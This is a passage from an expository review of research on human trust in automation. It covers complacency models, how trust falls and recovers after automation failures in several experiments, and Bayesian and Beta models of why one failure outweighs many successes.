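The life-support task offers some evidence that the effort of checking matters. For the most complex faults, students could fully verify the diagnosis only by operating the system's controls and watching what happened. In the earlier of the two experiments, Manzey and colleagues found that students verified these faults less completely than simpler ones. The difference was largest among students with the most highly automated aid, and they mainly left out the control actions. The same trained students who opened nearly every necessary reading thus checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. The complex faults also differed in other ways, so effort may not be the whole reason.

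Training probably also helped. The students had hours of it, whereas the programmers did two short practice problems. Experience with AI agents seems a poor substitute for being taught what to look for, since programmers who often used them were no better at resolving silent defects than those who seldom did. Greater skill in Python, however, was associated with better results.

Explicit warnings seem a weaker explanation because participants in both experiments received them, though the difference in wording might matter. The students were given a specific instruction, to always cross-check the aid's diagnoses. The programmers were told that passing the automatic checks was no guarantee, and had to work out for themselves what to do about it.

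The choice of measure may explain more of the contrast than any of these. The students' checking lasted in the sense that they opened the right readings when the aid was correct. By a similar count, the programmers' checking lasted too, since they went beyond the required checks on more than 90% of tasks in both rounds. But their checks could not always expose the defect, and they did not always understand the evidence.

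The groups were too small to show whether the students' ability to detect a wrong diagnosis faded. Both experiments could therefore have the same explanation, that people keep performing a check long after they have stopped paying much attention to the results. The students who opened every reading but could not report what was on the screen fit this explanation, though there were too few of them to prove it.

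### A model in which success trains people not to respond

An operator who has seen the automation fail may still check less over time because of ordinary learning, rather than trust or a decision to relax. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) explained complacency this way in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. A connectionist model is a computer simulation made of simple units joined by connections that strengthen or weaken with experience. In this one, the simulated operator learns whether a sign of trouble calls for a response.

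Suppose an operator is watching engine gauges. Under manual control, she has to respond when a gauge drifts out of range, and each response strengthens the connection between the drift and her action. When automation corrects the drift instead, she sees the same signal but doesn't act, and she begins to connect the two. After enough repetitions, doing nothing becomes her usual reaction, so she doesn't respond to a drifting gauge even when the automation has failed.

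If the experimenter gives her back control of the gauges for a while, she has to respond to drifting gauges again, and the weakened connection recovers. Some of that strength remains when the automation resumes, so she is more likely to react to its next failure. The "adaptive recovery" in the paper's title refers to this benefit of returning control, not to recovery after a failure.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) showed in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* that a short period of manual control can improve people's later monitoring of automation. Participants steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation while automation handled the engines, over three half-hour sessions. Every group detected automation failures poorly for the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes,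 as did the participants in another group whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard. A control group had automation throughout. Both groups with a manual period caught significantly more failures when automation resumed. About 40 minutes of the experiment remained, so the improvement outlasted the manual period, but the procedure did not require anyone to notice a failure first.

A simplified example, with invented numbers and not Farrell and Lewandowsky's equations, shows what this kind of learning implies for the time after a failure. In this example, an operator's tendency to respond to a fault lies between 0 and 1. Each fault she has to deal with moves it a tenth of the way towards 1, and each fault the automation deals with moves it a tenth of the way towards 0. If she starts at 0.9, 20 faults handled by the automation bring her down to 0.11. Ten faults under manual control then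 raise her to 0.69, and it takes 18 more automated successes to undo that. A single failure that she notices and deals with raises her only from 0.11 to 0.20, and six automated successes undo it.

On this account, extra vigilance after a failure should fade with the number of successes that follow, regardless of how much time passes. One failure should have a small effect that fades soon, while a period of manual work should have a larger and longer-lasting effect. A failure the operator never notices should not help her at all. If she accepts a silent defect as good code, she learns that no response was needed, just as she would from correct code.

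Neither experiment fits these predictions well. If people learn slowly, one correct task should reduce detection only a little, so a fall from one half to one in eleven is much too steep. If a single success had that large an effect, people should also do badly whenever the preceding task was correct, but the reconstruction above suggests that some did quite well. The students' checking did not fade over 20 correct diagnoses, although the model predicts at least some decline.

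The model may not apply to the students' task. In the flight simulation, automation handled the engines without any action from the operator. In the life-support task, students had to confirm or reject every diagnosis, and most opened the readings each time before doing so. They were practising the check throughout, so they had little chance to lose the habit while the automation was reliable. If this explanation is right, operators should keep checking for longer when a design requires a specific action at every decision than when it merely allows them to step in, though they may not pay attention to what they see.

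The simple version of the theory, in which the strength of a habit shifts gradually, also leaves out what people learn by being told. The programmers improved markedly after seeing their results once, and at least one of them changed strategy because of what he or she consciously concluded from those results. An operator may well have both a habit that builds up over many events and a belief that a single piece of news can overturn, and the two may fade at different rates.

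Farrell and Lewandowsky showed that their model reproduces several established findings: the basic decline in monitoring under automation, the effect of constant versus variable reliability, the effect of task complexity, and the benefit of returning control to the operator from time to time. These findings don't cover what operators do after noticing a failure, so the model's predictions about that period are still untested. A direct test would have operators notice a failure, vary how many correct outputs follow it (perhaps none, one, five or 20), and then present an error that only their own checking could reveal. The model implies that detection should decline gradually as that number increases, and more slowly for operators who had spent some time doing the work by hand.

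## How far does trust fall, and how long does it take to return?

If each success after a failure weakens an operator's habit of checking, it should also rebuild her trust. Results differ on how quickly. Trust recovered within a few trials of a fault in a simulated juice plant, and within one or two ratings of a malfunction in a simulated car. But people who saw a question-answering system give five confidently wrong answers were still betting less than others at the end of the session, up to 45 questions later. In another experiment, trust kept falling while the automation improved from chance-level to perfect accuracy.

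### Pump faults in a pasteurization plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published the best known of these experiments in 1992. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) explains that they could set each of these to automatic or control it by hand. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, by Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), reports that they completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one.

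*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) describes an experiment in which a pump in a plant failed for one trial on one day and for every trial on another. A faulty pump kept running, but its rate differed from the participant's setting by an average of 15% to 35%, depending on the size of the fault. Trust rose steadily while the plant worked properly, fell when a pump failed and recovered shortly afterwards.

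*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the simulated plant. In the first, trust changed over several trials, whether the fault was temporary or continuous. The second examined when operators took over by hand. Trust alone did not determine this, because an operator who distrusts a pump may also doubt that she can run it better herself. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's general preference for manual or automatic control accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. In the fourth experiment, operators looked more often at automation they distrusted. This is some evidence that people check automation less as they trust it more, although students in the life-support experiment kept checking as their trust returned.

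The instructions may have made trust appear to recover faster than it did. According to them, participants would assess the plant's performance by its predictability and dependability, and by their faith and trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that this wording could tie the ratings to performance. A participant who believed she was rating the plant's performance would have good reason to rate it highly as soon as the pump worked again, even if she still felt wary of it.

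### The trust transfer function

Lee and Moray summarised the rise and fall of trust in an equation, which they called a trust transfer function. It takes the plant's faults and performance as inputs and gives a trust rating as output. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, restate it with its coefficients:

trust(t) = 0.570 × trust(t−1) − 0.740 × fault(t) + 0.740 × 0.400 × fault(t−1) + 0.062 × performance(t) − 0.062 × 0.210 × performance(t−1)

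t is the current trial and t−1 the one before. Trust is the rating from 1 to 10, and performance is the plant's output as a percentage of the best possible. Fault is coded 0 when nothing is wrong, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%. The full model also has a random term for everything else that affects the rating.

The first term carries over 57% of the previous trial's trust. The second subtracts 0.74 points for each step on the fault scale, so the largest fault immediately lowers trust by almost three points. The third term is positive because trust recovers faster after a fault than the first term alone would allow. It reduces the loss remaining one trial after the fault from 57% to 17% (0.57 minus 0.40). The two performance terms work in the same way. If output drops for a single trial, trust falls by 0.062 points for each percentage point of the drop, and 36%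 of the loss in trust remains on the next trial.

Suppose the plant has been running at 80% for a long time, which gives a steady trust of 9.1. Then a pump develops the largest fault for one trial, and output falls to 70%. These performance figures are invented, but the coefficients are Lee and Moray's.

| Trial | Fault code | Performance | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 80% | 9.1 |
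| During the fault | 4 | 70% | 5.5 |
| First trial afterwards | 0 | 80% | 8.4 |
| Second | 0 | 80% | 8.7 |
| Third | 0 | 80% | 8.9 |
| Fourth | 0 | 80% | 9.0 |

On the faulty trial, trust falls to 5.53 points: 5.19 carried over, minus 2.96 for the fault, plus 4.34 for current performance, minus 1.04 to correct for earlier performance. On the next trial it rises to 8.39, recovering about four-fifths of the loss. The remaining gap then shrinks by 43% on each further trial.

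If the fault continues, the equation predicts that trust will keep falling. Leaving aside any change in output, trust drops 2.96 points on the first faulty trial, is 3.46 points below its original level after the second, and settles about 4.1 points below it. An operator's trust therefore takes several trials to adjust fully to a lasting fault, but most of the drop comes on the first.

The equation goes back only one trial because, as Raeth and Reising explain, Lee and Moray found that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. Older trials still affect the prediction, because the previous rating already contains their effects. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) supports this simple form. It modelled how supervisors' trust followed an autonomous system's performance and concluded that a single rate of decay was a reasonable approximation.

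The equation is much weaker evidence that trust recovers fully. With these coefficients, trust always returns to the level that current performance supports after a temporary fault, whatever the fault's size and however many came before it. The equation therefore could not represent a permanent loss even if some operators had suffered one. Raeth and Reising had to add a term that limits how far trust can recover when danger is high in order to apply the equation to combat pilots. They based that term on conjecture and ran it only in simulation.

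If performance stays above about 88%, the model also predicts that trust will settle above 10, the top of the scale. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) notes that such predictions have to be cut off at the boundary, and that a linear equation doesn't capture how trust stabilises as someone gets used to a system. An operator's hundredth success should change her trust less than her second, but the equation treats them alike. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the model may apply only to the experiment it came from, since other tasks have no obvious equivalent of its fault and performance scores.

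The finding that trust recovers has held up better than the exact numbers. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) ran new experiments with a reprogrammed milk pasteurizer and a driving simulator, and found that error-free operation could restore trust lost to a fault. In the pasteurizer, however, failures had relatively little effect on trust.

### An automated car that pulled over

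In two simulator experiments published in 2019, researchers at Ulm University measured how drivers' trust changed when a self-driving car malfunctioned. The car drove itself along a motorway and overtook other vehicles while the driver played a game on a tablet. Drivers filled in a trust questionnaire with a seven-point scale after each overtaking manoeuvre. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for some drivers instead of overtaking normally. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, and the driver then took the wheel briefly.

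In the second experiment, half the drivers learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also practised such a stop. The other drivers learned only that the car had a safe mode in case of malfunction.

| Drivers | Before | Just after | Next rating | End of automated drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
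| Experiment 1, malfunction (16) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Experiment 1, no malfunction (15) | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Experiment 2, malfunction, little information (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Experiment 2, no malfunction, little information (13) | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
| Experiment 2, malfunction, full explanation (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| Experiment 2, no malfunction, full explanation (11) | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |

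Without the explanation, the malfunction lowered trust by about half a point, and one more stretch of normal driving restored nearly all of it. Trust then rose above its earlier level. By the end, drivers who had met a malfunction did not differ significantly in trust from those who had not. The groups were small, so a lasting loss of half a point could have gone unnoticed, but there was no sign of one. In the first experiment the malfunction group ended with higher trust, and in the second the group with little information had trusted the car less than its comparison group from the start.

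Part of the dip may come from the questionnaire. Drivers usually answered five questions about trust, but just after the malfunction they answered seven, plus others about the car's reliability and competence. The researchers suspect that the longer questionnaire made people more critical. The effect is probably small compared with the half-point fall, because trust dipped by about a tenth of a point at the same rating in two groups whose car had worked perfectly.

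Drivers who received the full explanation barely lowered their ratings after the malfunction, and the researchers conclude that transparent information can prevent the dip. This is plausible, since a driver who expects a stop learns little from it. But the researchers found a significant dip in one group and no significant dip in the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two dips. In a rough comparison based on the published figures, the rating after the malfunction was 0.45 points below the average of the neighbouring ratings in the group with little information and 0.12 points below in the fully informed group. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven (p ≈ 0.14).

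It is also unclear whether the explanation or the practice helped. Everyone in the first experiment had also practised an emergency stop, but without hearing why one might happen, and the malfunction still lowered their trust by 0.63 points. This suggests that the explanation helped, though only by comparison between experiments. Because of the practice, the malfunction in the first experiment was not the drivers' first. Of the drivers in the table, only the 11 given little information in the second experiment experienced their first malfunction during the drive.

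In the first experiment, trust did not always recover quickly. The car twice asked drivers to take over, which was a planned handover at the limit of the system's abilities rather than a failure. Trust dipped at the first request and then recovered. After the second request, late in the drive, it fell and kept falling through the final rating, whether or not the car had malfunctioned earlier. Among drivers whose car had never malfunctioned, trust fell from 5.72 to 5.12 and then to 5.02. The final rating also used the longer questionnaire, which may account for some of the decline. Still, drivers may take a second interruption as a sign that more will follow.

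### Five confidently wrong answers

The slowest recovery occurred in an experiment with a simulated AI system. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed each participant 60 questions, each with an answer and the system's confidence in it as a percentage. They invented the questions so that nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants used the confidence figure to decide whether the answer was right, and bet between 0 and 10 cents on their decision. They then found out whether the system was right and how much they had won or lost.

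Normally the system was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right, and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. For one group, the system behaved this way throughout. For another group, it answered questions 11 to 15 wrong with a confidence between 70% and 100%, then returned to normal for the last 45 questions.

The group that saw the confidently wrong answers bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the comparison group. Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared each participant's bets before and after question 15, allowing for any steady trend over the session, and estimated a drop of 1.4 cents. Their statistical model treats the drop as a permanent step, so it cannot show whether the effect fades. The pasteurization equation makes the opposite assumption, that the effect must fade.

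Better evidence on recovery comes from a further set of groups that saw between one and nine confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Drop in bets (cents) | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct decisions up to question 40 | Correct decisions after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% | 207 |
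| 1 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% | 188 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% | 193 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% | 158 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% | 147 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% | 118 |

Bets did not recover in any group. After five errors, participants bet 1.2 cents less than the comparison group in the earlier period and 1.5 cents less in the later one. After nine errors, the gap was 1.0 cent in both periods. Even after one error, participants still bet 0.4 cents less, although their drop of 0.5 cents was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

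The drop grew with the number of errors up to five, then levelled off or shrank. Perhaps people had already concluded by then that the confidence figure was useless. The pattern may also be noise, since the groups in the main experiment seem to have had only about 30 people each, and winnings did not fall steadily with the number of errors either.

Participants' judgment recovered better than their bets. After nine errors, they made correct decisions on 72% of questions up to question 40 and 84% afterwards, while the comparison group stayed at 92%. They had largely learned to use the confidence figures again but kept betting cautiously. This caution cost them money, because when a right decision wins as much as a wrong one loses, anyone who is right more than half the time earns the most, on average, by betting the full 10 cents. After the errors, the five-error group won about 4.0 cents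 per question, compared with 5.2 cents in the comparison group.

Another group saw five right answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. This lowered their bets less than the confidently wrong answers lowered the others' bets. But they won only 4.2 cents per question, so underconfidence reduced their winnings nearly as much as overconfidence reduced the others'.

High bets show trust in the confidence figure, or in one's own reading of it, which is narrower than trust in the system, because a participant who was sure that an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents on that and win. Participants had seen the system give wrong answers from the beginning, about three in ten, but the confidence figure first failed as a warning at question 11. The effect may have lasted because losing the ability to tell good answers from bad is worse for an operator than one extra mistake by the system.

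The paper describes recovery as very slow, but the whole session took an average of 6.7 minutes, and the last 45 questions would have taken about five of those. The effect lasted through 45 good examples, but nobody knows whether these participants would still have been cautious the next morning.

Distrust also spread to questions on which the system had been reliable. In a separate test, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and made the system confidently wrong on only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, on the other.

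When Dhuliawala and colleagues then tried to predict each bet, the participant's average earlier bet was the most useful predictor, ahead of the system's confidence in the current answer. This resembles the large weight on previous trust in the pasteurization equation, but it need not mean that distrust lingers, because some people bet more than others throughout.

### Advice that improved from 50% to 100%

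In the experiments so far, the automation worked reasonably well before it failed. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University in Canada studied automation that performed badly at first and then improved. On each of 300 trials, participants saw a pattern of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and decided which colour covered more of it. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. An automated aid gave a recommendation before participants decided. Every ten trials, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

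For 53 participants, the aid was right 50% of the time in the first block of 50 trials, and its accuracy rose by ten points in each block until it reached 100%. For another 45, its accuracy started at 100% and fell to 50% in the same steps. Trust fell in both groups. With the worsening aid, trust started high and held up for a while before declining. With the improving aid, trust declined steadily and did not recover in the last block, when the aid was always right.

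The researchers suspected the aid had started too badly, since 50% is no better than guessing. In a second experiment, 49 people worked with an aid that began at 70%, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off.

The lab offers two explanations for the continued fall in the first experiment. People may have decided early that the aid was worthless and stopped paying attention to it. Nobody told them whether the aid's answers were right, either, so anyone who had stopped comparing its answers with their own could not discover that it had improved.

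Missing feedback cannot be the full explanation, because participants in the second experiment had none either and their trust grew. The bad first impression explanation is also doubtful. If early experience had fixed people's opinion, those with the 50% aid should have been more sceptical from the start than those with the 70% aid, but in the first block they trusted it more. The groups also differed in more than their starting point. The aid in the second experiment was right 90% of the time overall, compared with 75% in the first, and was perfect for half the session, so its users had far more opportunity to notice that it was good.

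Participants with the improving aid also became more accurate as the aid did, even though they said they trusted it less and less. They were apparently still following it at least some of the time, perhaps when they had no idea of the answer themselves. So this experiment shows that reported trust did not grow, but not that people abandoned the automation. It also does not strictly test recovery from a first failure, because the aid was not reliable to begin with.

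### Why trust returned in some experiments and not others

| Experiment | What went wrong | What followed | Information about outcomes | Measure | Course of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasteurization plant | A pump missed its setting, for one trial or many | Normal operation after the one-trial fault | Visible in the plant | Rating | Recovered within several trials |
| Ulm car | One emergency stop | Normal driving | Visible on the road | Rating | Recovered within one or two ratings |
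| Dhuliawala and colleagues | One to nine confidently wrong answers | 70% correct, with useful confidence figures | Given after every question | Bet | No recovery in the session |
| Dalhousie colour task | Advice right only half the time at first | Steady improvement to 100% | None | Rating | Continued to fall |

The number of failures, the obvious difference between the car and the question-answering system, probably affects how far trust falls more than whether it recovers. Bets fell further after five errors than after one, but they did not recover in either case. Similarly, the pasteurization equation predicts that trust falls by four points if the largest fault lasts for five trials, but is only about 0.1 points below its old level after five normal trials. If people responded to wrong answers as Lee and Moray's participants responded to faulty pumps, five failures in a row would not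 prevent trust from recovering.

What people saw after the failure may matter more. The car drove perfectly after its emergency stop, and everyone could see that the fault had passed. The question-answering system kept getting about three answers in ten wrong. Although it correctly reported low confidence in those answers, people still saw errors, and nothing showed them when the confidence figures had become reliable again. The life-support experiment falls between these two cases, because the aid made no further mistakes for a long time but trust returned only slowly.

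Starting reliability could work similarly. A driver who has seen one malfunction in an otherwise faultless trip can treat it as an exception, but someone whose aid has been wrong on half of 50 trials has no good record to weigh against the errors. The two Dalhousie experiments suggest that later improvement does little for trust if early performance is below some level, but they compare only two starting points, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to them.

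Dhuliawala and colleagues gave feedback after every question, so feedback alone is evidently not enough to restore trust. It may still be necessary, because someone who has stopped watching the automation needs feedback to learn that it now deserves more trust. This would help to explain the Dalhousie result.

The experiments also differed in what was at stake, which is hard to separate from how they measured trust. The simulated car parked itself safely after the malfunction, so nobody was hurt, and drivers risked nothing by saying afterwards that they trusted it. In the experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants could lose up to 10 cents on each confidently wrong answer and on each later bet. The researchers chose bets partly because people's actions can differ from what they report. A driver who rated the car 5.7 out of 7 soon after it broke down might have been less willing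 to bet on its next manoeuvre.

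## Why does one failure outweigh many successes?

Trust asymmetry is the finding that one failure lowers trust by more than one success raises it. Someone who gave every outcome equal weight would show it too, so the asymmetry alone does not establish a bias against machines. To test for bias, researchers have to compare the measured asymmetry with the asymmetry they would expect without bias.

### How far trust moves after each outcome

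In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle measured the asymmetry trial by trial. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they saw two pictures and chose the one they thought they had seen before. An automated aid recommended one of the two. Participants then made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

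| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | +1.9 |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | +1.2 |

The fairest comparisons keep the participant's answers the same and change only the aid's. When both of the participant's choices were wrong, trust in the aid fell 4.2 points after a wrong recommendation and rose 1.6 after a correct one. When both choices were correct, the fall was 3.7 points and the rise 1.2. A failure therefore changed trust about three times as much as a success.

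The final outcome also affected trust. When participants first chose the correct picture but then followed the aid's wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points, compared with 3.7 when they kept their own answer. The researchers call this outcome bias, since the aid made the same mistake in both cases. It suggests that an operator who catches a failure loses about a quarter less trust than one who is misled by it. However, participants chose whether to follow the aid, and those who gave up a correct answer on its advice probably trusted it more at that moment than those who ignored it, so they had more trust to lose.

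After a correct recommendation, trust rose more when participants had first chosen wrongly (1.9 points) than when they had already known the answer (1.2 points). After a wrong recommendation that participants ended up agreeing with, trust fell slightly more when their first choice had been correct (5.0 points) than when it had been wrong (4.2 points), though this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). People seem to judge an aid partly by whether it does better than they would alone.

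These participants experienced between 4 and 12 failures in 40 trials. The figures therefore apply to the ordinary mistakes of a fairly unreliable aid, and the first failure after a long run of success could have a different effect.

### What an unbiased learner would do

Suppose an operator knows nothing about a new system and considers every reliability from 0% to 100% equally likely. She can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, to estimate the chance that the next output will be right. The estimate is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two.

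After 20 successes in a row, her estimate is 21/22, or 95.5%. If the next output is wrong, her estimate drops 4.2 percentage points to 21/23, or 91.3%. If it is right, her estimate rises only 0.2 points to 22/23, or 95.7%. She gives both outcomes the same weight, but she already expects a success, so another one changes her estimate very little. After a failure, she needs 21 more successes to restore her estimate to 95.5% (42/44, which equals 21/22).

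The number of successes needed to make up for a failure equals the estimated odds of success just before it, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. That is four successes at an estimate of 80%, nine at 90% and 99 at 99%. If a is the number of successes plus one and b is the number of failures plus one, the estimated odds are a/b. One failure and k further successes change them to (a + k)/(b + 1), which equals a/b when k = a/b.

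After a longer run of successes, one failure lowers the operator's estimate of the automation's reliability by less, but the estimate takes longer to recover. After 200 straight successes, a failure lowers the estimate only from 99.5% to 99.0%, but it then takes 201 more successes to return to 99.5%.

Someone who gives recent outcomes more weight than old ones needs fewer successes to recover. Suppose each success moves her estimate a tenth of the way to 100%, and each failure moves it a tenth of the way to 0%. Starting from 95%, a failure lowers her estimate by 9.5 points, while a success would have raised it by half a point. The failure still has 19 times the effect, matching the 19-to-1 odds of success. But about ten successes bring her back to 95%, instead of 19, because each success raises her estimate more when it is further below 100%.

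When people learn from a system's performance, those who already trust it more lose more trust after a failure and gain less after a success. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) reports that people who watched a robot clear a table seemed to follow this pattern.

If we read trust ratings as estimates of reliability, a failure should move an unbiased learner's trust 2.6 to 3.1 times as far as a success when the estimate is between 72% and 76%. At the end of the session with the recognition aid, the three groups' average ratings were 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6, in order of the aid's reliability. Their mean is about 71, which gives an expected ratio of 2.4, so the measured asymmetry was only slightly larger than an unbiased learner would have shown. But a rating of 71 out of 100 need not mean that someone expects the aid to be right 71% of the time, so the close match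 may be partly luck.

An unbiased learner's gains shrink as her trust rises, so under this explanation people with the 90% aid should have gained much less from each success than people with the 70% aid. The researchers found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes, which seems to go against the explanation, but the final ratings suggest that there was an effect. If every success had added 1.6 points and every failure had taken away 4.3 in both groups, the 90% group should have finished about 46 points above the 70% group, assuming they started level, but it finished 25 points above.

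In the life-support experiment the failure came first, so the rule alone does not explain why students seemed to need about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their initial trust. Someone with no prior opinion starts at 50%, falls to 33% after an opening failure, and is back at 50% after one success. The students would have needed about 20 successes only if they had started out believing that the aid was right about 95% of the time. They may have, given their instructions and the faultless practice run. How firmly they believed it would affect how far their estimate fell, but not how many successes they needed to recover, which depends only on the odds they started with.

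### Giving failures their own weight

To allow for a real bias, a model must let a failure count for more than a success. Guo and Yang's model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* does this with four numbers for each person. It represents trust by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two quantities, alpha and beta. Predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

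trust = alpha / (alpha + beta)

Each success adds a fixed success weight to alpha, and each failure adds a fixed failure weight to beta. The starting values of alpha and beta describe the person's attitude before any experience of the system. If both start at 1 and both weights are 1, the model is the unbiased learner described above.

The number of successes needed to make up for a failure follows in the same way as before. A failure and k successes change the ratio of alpha to beta into (alpha + k × success weight) / (beta + failure weight). Trust is back at its old level when this equals alpha/beta, which gives:

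k = (failure weight / success weight) × (alpha / beta)

The first factor is the bias, and the second is the ordinary odds. Even with equal weights, a failure moves trust more than a success does whenever trust is above 50%. This asymmetry alone is therefore not evidence that someone gives failures extra weight.

| Trust just before the failure | Successes needed, equal weights | Successes needed, failures count double |
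|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 |
| 95% | 19 | 38 |
| 99% | 99 | 198 |

Most of the variation in the table comes from the level of trust. Raising it from 80% to 99% multiplies the count by about 25, while doubling the weight of failures doubles the count.

Weighting failures more heavily than successes also leaves trust permanently too low. With equal weights, a person's trust eventually settles at the system's true reliability. If failures count double, it settles at 82% for a system that is right 90% of the time. Final ratings therefore offer another way to check for bias in the recognition experiment, where all three groups finished below the aid's reliability. If those ratings were settled estimates of reliability, failures must have counted 1.8 times as much as successes in the 70% group, 1.4 times in the 80% group and 2.0 times in the 90% group. This bias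 is moderate, and larger than the sizes of the individual changes suggested. But 40 trials may have been too few for trust to settle, and a few very distrustful people could have pulled the averages down.

Guo and Yang fitted their model to trust ratings from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. A detector with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90% helped them, and they rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. The fitted weight for failures was generally larger than the weight for successes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions had a root mean square error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's transfer function. Guo and Yang did not test a version of their model with equal weights, so its accuracy does not show that the extra weight on failures was needed.

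### Three types of people

Individuals differ widely from the average. Guo and Yang found three groups when they sorted participants by how closely the model fitted their trust ratings and how high those ratings were. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust much as the model predicts, "oscillators" gave ratings that swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. The name "Bayesian decision makers" is slightly misleading, because the model also fits people who weight failures and successes unequally, which does not follow from Bayes' rule here.

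In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) found the same three groups among 130 people doing a similar drone task with a worse detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time. The last three columns below come from the average values they fitted for each group.

| Type | People | Starting trust | Success weight | Failure weight | Failure weight ÷ success weight |
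|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 64% | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.85 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 18% | 0.43 | 6.48 | 15 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.07 | About 1.8 |
| Everyone | 130 | 53% | 1.64 | 2.57 | 1.6 |

Participants in this experiment gave failures about 1.6 times the weight of successes overall, but the 25 disbelievers accounted for the whole excess and for nearly half of the total failure weight. The 91 Bayesian decision makers, 70% of the sample, gave failures slightly less weight than successes on average, so the typical participant showed no sign of overreacting to failures.

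The disbelievers' ratio of 15 may not mean that they reacted strongly to failures either. Suppose a participant ignored the detector's performance and rated her trust at 12 out of 100 after every trial, close to the disbelievers' typical rating. Because the detector was right about two-thirds of the time, a model that gives her experience any weight can keep predicting 12 only if it counts each failure about 14 times as heavily as each success. The fitted weights therefore can't show whether a participant reacted strongly to failures or made up her mind at the start.

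Disbelievers checked the pictures themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers, and followed the detector without checking on 18%, compared with 42%. The extra checking lowered their scores on the steering task and did not significantly improve their detection scores, which rewarded speed as well as accuracy.

Chung and Yang tried to predict a person's type from a questionnaire completed beforehand. Their method was right 70% of the time, but so many participants were Bayesian decision makers that assigning everyone to that group would have done about as well.

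### Negativity bias and the expectation of perfect machines

Psychologists have offered reasons why people might react more strongly to failure than the odds justify. The most general is negativity bias, the tendency of bad events to influence judgments more than good events of the same size. In the Beta model, this means the failure weight is larger than the success weight.

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, found that negative events affected public trust in the people who manage hazards such as nuclear power much more than positive events did. He attributed this to an "asymmetry principle", according to which trust is easier to destroy than to create. Part of the difference may be that an accident at a nuclear plant is a definite event that people hear about, while a day of safe operation is not news.

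Prior attitudes may also be responsible. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found the same asymmetry. Because the public already tended to oppose such food, the researchers asked whether bad news carried more information or whether people gave more credit to news that fitted their views. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found, in two surveys, that both people's initial trust in an industry and whether the news was good or bad mattered.

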